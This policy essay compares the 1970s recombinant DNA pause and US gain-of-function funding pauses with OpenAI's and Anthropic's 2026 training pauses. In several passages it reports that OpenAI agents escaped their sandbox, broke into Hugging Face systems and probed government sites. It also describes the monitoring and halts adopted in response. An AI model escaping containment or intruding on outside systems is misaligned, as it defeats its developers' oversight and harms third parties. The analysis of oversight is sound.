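Writers on AI had been drawing on Asilomar for years. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* called the dispute over recombinant DNA a useful precedent for regulating AI research. Grace made the most careful comparison in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff later wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence. Grace found that both technologies posed new risks that were hard to assess and might be too harmful to learn about by trial and error. The two large differences were in who led the response and how soon the risks were expected. Leading biologists had organised the response to recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments already planned, while most AI safety work concerned risks at least fifteen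 years away.

Both differences had shrunk by the autumn of 2026. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August 2026) reports that more than 200 Nobel laureates had joined the Vatican in calling for a global slowdown, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to prepare a mechanism for a possible pause. OpenAI's test agents had also escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

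In October the comparison reached a general audience. In a letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026), Newsday reader Michael Hadjiargyrou urged AI companies and scientists to hold a meeting like Asilomar and write safety guidelines, but he did not ask for a pause. On public radio, Fountain (2026) asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. He described the obstacle as a collective action problem in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) covered the same question the next day. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) reported in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had used the term "collective action problem" in September.

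Biologists had a collective action problem too, since a laboratory that waited might lose a discovery to one that did not. They solved it because the main rivals signed the same letter, most depended on NIH funding, and waiting delayed each by only a few months. AI companies could copy the joint letter fairly easily. But they pay for training with private money, so no funder has as much influence over them as the NIH had over biologists, and a company that waits may lose customers and investors as well as credit.

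August concludes that a pause will probably not come, because no company or country can risk stopping first, and proposes rules that would not require anyone to slow down. Developers would register their most advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and let independent auditors into their testing environments. These rules are closer to the guidelines of 1976 than to the moratorium. But biologists agreed to resume work once they had a credible plan for containment, with weakened bacteria as a second barrier in case the first failed. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox suggests that AI developers cannot yet rely on even the first barrier.

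## The American funding pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make certain viruses more harmful or more contagious. As the main funder, it chose which experiments to pause, and it took more than three years to settle the rules for resuming them. By contrast, the biologists who halted some recombinant DNA work in 1974 chose the experiments themselves and within seven months agreed on graded rules for resuming.

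### From the ferret studies to the funding pause

The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infected people but killed an estimated 60 per cent of those who caught it. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such experiments wanted to learn which mutations could start a pandemic before they appeared in nature, so that health agencies could watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker might start a pandemic.

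In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily suspended the H5N1 transmission studies. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed the studies a year later and that the government published new rules for the work in February 2013.

Then federal laboratories had a run of accidents. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes two of them. In June 2014 a lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax, and a few weeks later staff at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Another federal laboratory mishandled a dangerous flu virus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they suggested that even the most respected laboratories could not reliably contain the pathogens they handled.

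### What the government stopped paying for

On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for research reasonably expected to make certain respiratory viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The pause covered all influenza viruses, including mild ones, and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Officials chose these viruses because they can make people very ill and can spread through the air, so an escape might cause a pandemic.

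The announcement only encouraged researchers to stop work already under way, whether their money was federal or private. In a set of questions and answers that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped the relevant experiments by researchers it had hired under contract, but that researchers with grants could still decide for themselves. Those with grants probably could not continue for long, because the pause also covered "continuation funding", the money for later years of a project, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Only researchers with private money could carry on indefinitely.

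### What continued

Laboratories could keep studying natural strains of all three viruses unless they expected their tests to make a strain more dangerous. Flu surveillance, which tracks the strains circulating in people and animals, could continue on the same condition. The pause did not cover computer modelling or experiments on isolated genes that did not produce a virus able to infect and multiply. Vaccine and drug research could continue if it did not require an enhanced virus. The announcement did not require laboratories to destroy enhanced viruses they already had.

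The pause stopped some of this permitted work. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told a federal advisory board in October that NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The questions and answers published the next month confirmed that surveillance should continue.

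The exemption for isolated genes also let researchers substitute other experiments for the paused ones. During the pause, Kawaoka's group used a system that contained no live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammal cells. When the pause ended, Kawaoka said the group would propose testing the effect of those mutations on the virus itself. The pause had delayed the last and most dangerous step, while the group continued to work out which experiments to do next.

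### Twenty-one projects, ten exemptions

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects at 14 institutions, asking them to assess whether the pause applied to their work. The number of affected projects changed as officials and researchers reviewed the experiments in detail. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins eventually gave the total as 21, of which ten later received funding through exemptions.

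An exemption required the head of the funding agency to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Agency staff screened the requests first and forwarded those they thought might qualify. The agency that had chosen to fund a project therefore also decided whether it was too urgent to stop. Nearly half of the projects restarted before the government had written the policy they had been paused to wait for. NIH may have paused too many projects at the start, or it may have been generous with exemptions afterwards.

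Two of the other projects show how a funder can halt one line of work without closing a laboratory. Both studied how bird flu viruses become able to spread among mammals, and both had passed scientific review in 2013. When the pause began, the experiments stopped and the scientists used the money for other research under the same awards, according to *Research Reviews*, published by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

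NIH referred both projects for a new review in 2018, after the pause ended. The reviewers approved them with changes intended to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIH released the money in 2019, after the researchers had waited more than four years. Support for one project ended in August 2020, leaving less than two years for the work.

### A mouse for testing MERS treatments

In 2014 scientists had no rodent in which to test treatments for MERS, which had recently emerged in the Middle East. Kanta Subbarao, a biologist at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research, wanted to create one. Her group had done so for SARS by producing a form of the virus that made mice sicker, and she hoped to do the same for MERS.

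The experiment met the government's definition because it was intended to make the virus more harmful to mice, which are mammals. But a virus that has adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people and may be less so, although nobody can be certain without testing it. The work was also meant to provide the kind of benefit that the government said it wanted to protect. Subbarao told the advisory board that the moratorium would stop this work during "an ongoing outbreak", and another MERS researcher pointed out that a dozen more people had fallen ill in the previous few weeks.

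A definition limited to viruses made more dangerous to humans would not have covered the mouse experiment. It would also have been harder to apply, because scientists cannot ethically infect people to test the danger and rely on animals such as ferrets instead. Even the ferret studies that started the dispute would have been hard to classify. The government instead used a broad test and allowed officials to grant exceptions, which left much of the decision to the agencies.

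### A one-year process that took three

The government planned to end the pause within a year. An advisory board of outside experts would spend about six months weighing the risks and benefits and consulting scientists. Officials would then write a policy over the next three months, and the pause would end when the government adopted it. Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University who opposed the halt, took some comfort from this plan because researchers "at least know there is a process which is not open-ended".

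The board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and completed its recommendations in June 2016, twenty months after the pause began. The White House issued guidance to departments in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, published its own framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

More study did not settle the underlying disagreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents, so nobody can confidently say how likely an enhanced virus is to escape. The benefits are just as hard to estimate because they depend on pandemics that have not happened. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, still thought in 2017 that the experiments had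 "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness", while Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, continued to think they were needed to stay ahead of nature, which he called "the ultimate bioterrorist".

The pause could end while scientists still disagreed about whether the research was safe, because its end depended on a procedure. If the government had promised to wait until they agreed that it was safe, the pause might still be in force.

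### The review that replaced the pause

The 2017 framework covered any pathogen, not just the three groups of viruses covered by the pause, but only if the research was likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death in many of them. The pause had applied to a virus that became either more harmful or more transmissible, by any amount. A virus made somewhat more harmful or transmissible might therefore have fallen under the pause but not the framework.

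A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the reviewers noticed that it might involve such a pathogen, they recorded this but did not change its score. NIH staff then checked the proposals they were considering for funding and referred any that met the definition to a group drawn from across HHS. The group applied eight criteria. Among other things, the science had to be sound, the laboratory had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no feasible, safer method that would answer the question equally well. NIH made the final decision on funding.

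Lipsitch called this "a small step forward" but saw a flaw in the requirement about safer methods, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. He argued that the only certain way to learn whether a particular strain can become transmissible between ferrets is to try, so a proposal to do that would always meet the requirement, however little the answer mattered. The reviewers found that no equally effective and safer method existed for the two bird flu projects that had waited since 2014.

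The group had reviewed only four projects by 2024, and it rejected the dangerous parts of two of them. One was a network of flu research and surveillance centres, which NIH referred to the group in 2019 and then funded without the rejected experiments. The other was referred in 2024, and NIH did not fund any part of it.

### Did the definition let work escape review?

Four projects is a very small number for a review that critics and supporters had spent three years designing. NIH had found 21 in 2014, even though it considered only three groups of viruses. The narrower definition must account for part of the drop. Some laboratories may also have stopped proposing such experiments because they expected trouble, and letting NIH staff decide which of the projects they wanted to fund should go to the review group may have reduced the number further.

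The best-known disputed case is NIH-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that began during the pause. Scientists gave one bat coronavirus the surface proteins of several others and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Some critics argue that both the pause and the later review should have covered this work. Others, reportedly including NIH, answer that the original bat virus could already infect human cells, so the changes had not made it more transmissible.

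The argument is partly about when to apply the test. Under the 2014 and 2017 rules, the test was what researchers could reasonably expect before they started, so a harmless result does not prove that a review was unnecessary. A scientist who combines parts of little-known viruses may have no firm expectation either way, and the rules gave little guidance for such cases.

Covid exposed another weakness in the review process, because a reviewer could have concluded that such a virus was not virulent enough to need a special review. It killed a small share of the people it infected, about 1.1 per cent in the United States by one estimate, but it spread so easily that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisory board had proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

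Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had objected in 2017 to an exemption for surveillance, arguing that calling a project surveillance does not make a new strain less dangerous. The framework also left out some research regardless of how it defined a pathogen. HHS was the only department to set up a review in response to the White House guidance, and the rules did not bind researchers who used private money. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector.

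Many microbiologists worried more about rules that were too broad. A rule that covered every risky experiment would also cover studies of drug resistance, vaccines and ordinary infections. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would send more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). It was due to take effect in May 2025.

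### The suspension of 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until they had done so. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also required them to end funding for such research in China, other "countries of concern", and countries with inadequate oversight.

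The order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research sought or achieved any of seven outcomes and could cause "significant societal consequences", a phrase the order did not define. The outcomes included greater harm or transmissibility, resistance to treatments, evasion of vaccines, and a change in the species that an agent can infect. Several experts thought the wording so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

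NIH's *Implementation Update* (June 2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. NIAID staff listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged to fall outside it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a pause on the full list, according to an NIH post quoted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH had adjusted its own list in 2014 after asking researchers for details of their experiments, but in 2025 its leaders treated the same kind of judgement by their staff as a breach of the president's order.

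By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended awards that involved the disease. The 2014 pause did not cover tuberculosis, which is bacterial. The new definition probably did because it included drug resistance, a central subject of tuberculosis research.

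The microbiologists' fear thus proved well founded. In a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology, scientific organisations complained that the suspensions had stopped work "long recognized as essential to public health" and already under close scrutiny. Some of the suspended projects may have carried real risks, but about half of those on the list concerned tuberculosis, so the list was a poor guide to which experiments could start a pandemic.

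### The policy of 2026

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), is dated 20 July and was more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes much like those in the 2025 order. Research that only has the potential to produce such an outcome may receive funding after an independent review.

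| Rule | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | No new federal money without an exemption |
| Framework of 2017 | Any pathogen enhanced so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review by HHS before funding |
| Order of 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin, if the research seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Suspension until a new policy |
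| Policy of 2026 | Agents that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, with similar outcomes | Ban, or independent review if the danger is only potential |

Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if they found the risk justified, but under the new policy they must make sure that a project will not create one. Much depends on how they distinguish a potential for danger, which the policy defines as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by experts, from a substantial risk, which it does not define. Subbarao's mouse experiment would still be a hard case because it would aim to make a virus more harmful to an animal, and reviewers would have to decide whether that could seriously harm society. Under the policy, they would also have to weigh the value of research on treatments.

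Researchers must now state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. If a proposal might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps them analyse the risks and plan how to avoid a dangerous result. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases, and the funding agency decides. To catch projects that researchers have wrongly declared harmless, the body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year. A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

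These checks address the old complaint that funders decided for themselves which projects to send for review. ASPR says a federally funded research centre, rather than a department, will run the new body to protect its independence.

The policy still does not ban privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must report any dangerous research they do with other money, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls. The White House had asked for a strategy on private research within 180 days of the 2025 order. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group and states that a complete ban would need a new law. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, also remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. A separate group will monitor how AI affects biology.

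Scientists disagreed about the policy, as they had in 2014 and 2017. The American Society for Microbiology said its broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

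The government set a deadline of mid-October 2026 for setting up the independent body and mid-November for issuing detailed guidance. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that every project flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until both were in place. By then some projects had been paused for a year, which is how long the government had originally expected the 2014 pause to last.

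## Training pauses at AI companies in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in the summer and autumn of 2026, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next one. Both companies kept selling the models they had already released. These halts were short and voluntary, but they are the closest thing yet to a real training-only pause. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the companies already had products that customers used every day.

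### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models exceeded limits the company had set. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI restricted use before it restricted training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could restart.

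OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study how the model behaved. OpenAI didn't mention stopping pre-training.

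OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, in the past tense and without start or end dates. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as about to begin. The confusion is understandable because nobody outside the company could see whether it was training.

The July incident was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that level, Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI kept that commitment despite what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had never before paused any development over safety, according to the same report. But by early September it was releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026).

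The next pause followed an incident in September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. News of the halt came late in the month, hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again.

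OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training, and announced this on 23 October. The condition for resuming had no measurable threshold, and no outsider had to agree that OpenAI had met it. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings are a reason to want an outsider's confidence as well as the company's, though they don't prove that OpenAI resumed too early.

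ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services appear to have run as usual throughout the pause. OpenAI restricted only research and internal work, and the news reports mention no interruption for customers. The company also held its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, during the pause, as shown in a photograph with Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes research settings from those customers use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training, and this gave the company a reason to restrict unfinished models but not its products.

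### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next model in November 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights and the next model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was still unsatisfactory in January.

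In recent months the company had also moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and security. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. They were also setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and cleaning pre-training data, according to a TechCrunch extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

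Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that all of the company's current models were still available to customers in early December. The newest two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out on 9 November, three weeks before the delay was announced. However, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, and this delayed some launches. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model until staff tested it further.

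Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that it would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". By the company's own account, this substitution began within weeks. Researchers can use small experiments to choose better data or training methods, so that the large run achieves more when it begins. Starting the run six weeks late may therefore delay the finished model's abilities by less than six weeks.

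### Where the companies drew the line

OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pre-training. A law that froze only pre-training would not have covered any of the work OpenAI stopped that summer.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training of the most capable models | Pre-training of the next model |
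| Internal use restricted | Research work involving code or tools with possible internet access | Evaluation and other internal use of the most capable models | Full use of one frontier model; a 14-day wait before new ones may help with capabilities research |
| Length of the training halt | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Until 1 October | At least six weeks |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and public services | Public services | Smaller research and sales of current models |
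| Who judged when to resume | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Both companies also restricted some uses of finished or partly finished models. OpenAI did so because a model running in a research cluster could do damage inside or outside the cluster. After the summer pause, it required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the July incident. If the monitors raise a serious alarm, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it covers.

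For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Anthropic thus treats its own use of a new model as part of developing the next one.

OpenAI's restrictions mostly depended on where a model ran and what it could access, but Anthropic's wait depends on what the model is used for, which is much harder to check. If an engineer asks a new model to speed up a program that processes data, the work could be routine maintenance or a contribution to the next training run. To tell which, an inspector would need to see the request and know how the engineer planned to use the result. Measuring the computation would not be enough, since the model might do either job on the same chips.

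### A legal speed limit

Amodei had begun the public argument for slowing down in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

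Amodei also argued that a slowdown made sense in 2026 but not in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. He said the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk".

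Safety researchers need something to study, which is a good argument for keeping existing models available during a halt. But Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

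The same essay outlines a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The government could also block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference between the proposed wait and Anthropic's own 14-day wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might be extended.

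The effect of a waiting period before a company can use its new model depends on the period's length. Suppose a company finishes a significantly stronger model every 90 days and always uses the best model it is allowed to use to help develop the next. With a 14-day wait, its researchers use the previous model for 14 days and the new one for the remaining 76. With a 60-day wait, they have the new one for only 30 days. With a 90-day wait, they get it just as its successor is finished, so they are always one generation behind.

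If AI help speeds up development until the company finishes a new model every 45 days, a 14-day wait still leaves researchers 31 days with each new model, but a 90-day wait puts them two generations behind. A fixed wait therefore becomes a tighter limit as development accelerates, as a speed limit should. It never stops the research, because researchers can keep using the older models. Its effect also depends on how regulators define "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none significant by itself.

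Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing partly by what happens by default. In a pause, companies may not train stronger models until someone decides that they can do so safely. Under his proposal, they may keep training unless a model's abilities outpace its safeguards. But if safeguards failed to improve for a year, the government could use its power to block training and cause a year's pause. His reasons for thinking a pause is infeasible would then also apply to his proposal, particularly if China had not agreed to similar limits.

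### Can companies pace themselves?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". He and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day of the November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published one of their own, which proposed shared standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

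In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but argued that commercial ambition came first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf's main objection was to self-policing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Anthropic can send away an evaluator it has invited. If the evaluators earn much less than the engineers beside them, they may also hope for a job at the company.

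METR's work at Anthropic offers some evidence both for and against the independence of invited evaluators. The company let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. In early November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI itself. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes both that finding and the delay. Invited evaluators can evidently publish findings that matter to the public. But this finding would please people about to buy Anthropic's shares, so publishing it was not much of a test of METR's independence.

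The November proposal answers part of Karpf's objection, because it would make testing and embedded evaluators compulsory. It also raises suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf complained that Amodei favours regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt practices it already follows. A company with many safety staff would find such rules easier to meet than a smaller rival would. That is a reason to examine the rules closely, but rules that burden rivals may still be good.

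A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress drew further criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the bill did not include everything the company wanted. He said ideas such as pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could be turned into law (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

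By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him on state law and liability but called Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

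### Short delays and rivals who keep going

A six-week delay is very short compared with the year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk, especially when development is accelerating. Anthropic did not stop completely, and even if it had, it could still achieve in the remaining 46 weeks of a year what would once have taken 92, if it really is progressing twice as fast as a year earlier.

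Amodei defends six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. He estimates that a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He is probably right about the commercial sacrifice, but by his figures, a company that wants to stay in front can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts. That is a few months at most, far less than the time he would like for safety research.

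Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its power to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that other developers might not stop. Nine months later it delayed training without an agreement from any of them. Competition evidently leaves companies more room to pause than the February argument implied. Investors did not obviously object. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed and shareholders may have thought the delay too short to matter.

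Rivals kept working during the pauses. OpenAI had resumed training two months before Anthropic announced its delay, so their known halts did not overlap, and each lost time while the other worked. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A coordinated halt would avoid this, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing that third parties could verify. No such framework governed the autumn's pauses, which the companies decided on separately.

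### What a few weeks cannot test

None of these pauses lasted long enough to make maintenance difficult. A released model does not noticeably go out of date in a few weeks, and if a fault had required retraining, OpenAI could have waited or made an exception. During a pause of several years, such faults would accumulate, and developers would have to decide which repairs counted as forbidden training. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments, which suggests that even a short pause can delay work a company wants to continue.

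Users also never had to rely on ageing products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses, and Anthropic had released new models shortly before its delay. Customers therefore had no reason to demand an end to either company's halt. They might do so in the third year of a pause, particularly if companies in another country were offering much better products.

The companies also did not have to keep specialists idle. Anthropic gave its researchers other work for what might be a few weeks, and it had already planned the next large run. In a halt lasting years, some of those people would leave for countries or companies where training was still legal, and others would lose skills needed to resume it. The company would also have to pay for staff and computers without the prospect of a stronger product, which investors may tolerate for six weeks but probably not for years.

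A short voluntary pause is also a poor test of whether participants would secretly break a long compulsory one. A company gains little by training secretly during a halt of a few weeks, because it can soon resume openly at a time it chooses. During a long compulsory halt, a secret training run could put a company or government far ahead of those who obeyed, so inspectors would face much more determined attempts to deceive them.

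## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every halt described so far let people keep using the systems they already had. The halts differed in who depended on those systems and in how long everyone kept to the agreement.

| Halt | Step stopped | What stayed in use | Who depended on it | How they maintained it | How the halt ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Test explosions by three countries | Existing warheads, and newly built ones | Governments and armed forces | Inspections, calculations and a few hydronuclear experiments | The Soviet Union resumed testing; a narrower treaty followed in 1963 |
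| American nuclear tests since 1992 | Test explosions | Thousands of warheads | The government and armed forces | Stockpile stewardship | Still in force |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | Existing hybrids and older methods | The scientists themselves | Ordinary laboratory upkeep | A conference replaced it with graded rules after seven months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New federal money for enhancing three groups of viruses | Existing strains, surveillance, most vaccine research | Scientists and health agencies | Permitted research and ten exemptions | A review procedure replaced it after three years |
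| OpenAI, summer and September 2026 | Reinforcement learning, then all training of the most capable models | Released models | Customers | Normal operation; no long-term upkeep needed | OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough |
| Anthropic, summer and November 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, then pre-training of the next model | Released models | Customers | Normal operation; no long-term upkeep needed | The summer halt lasted several weeks; the later one runs until at least January |

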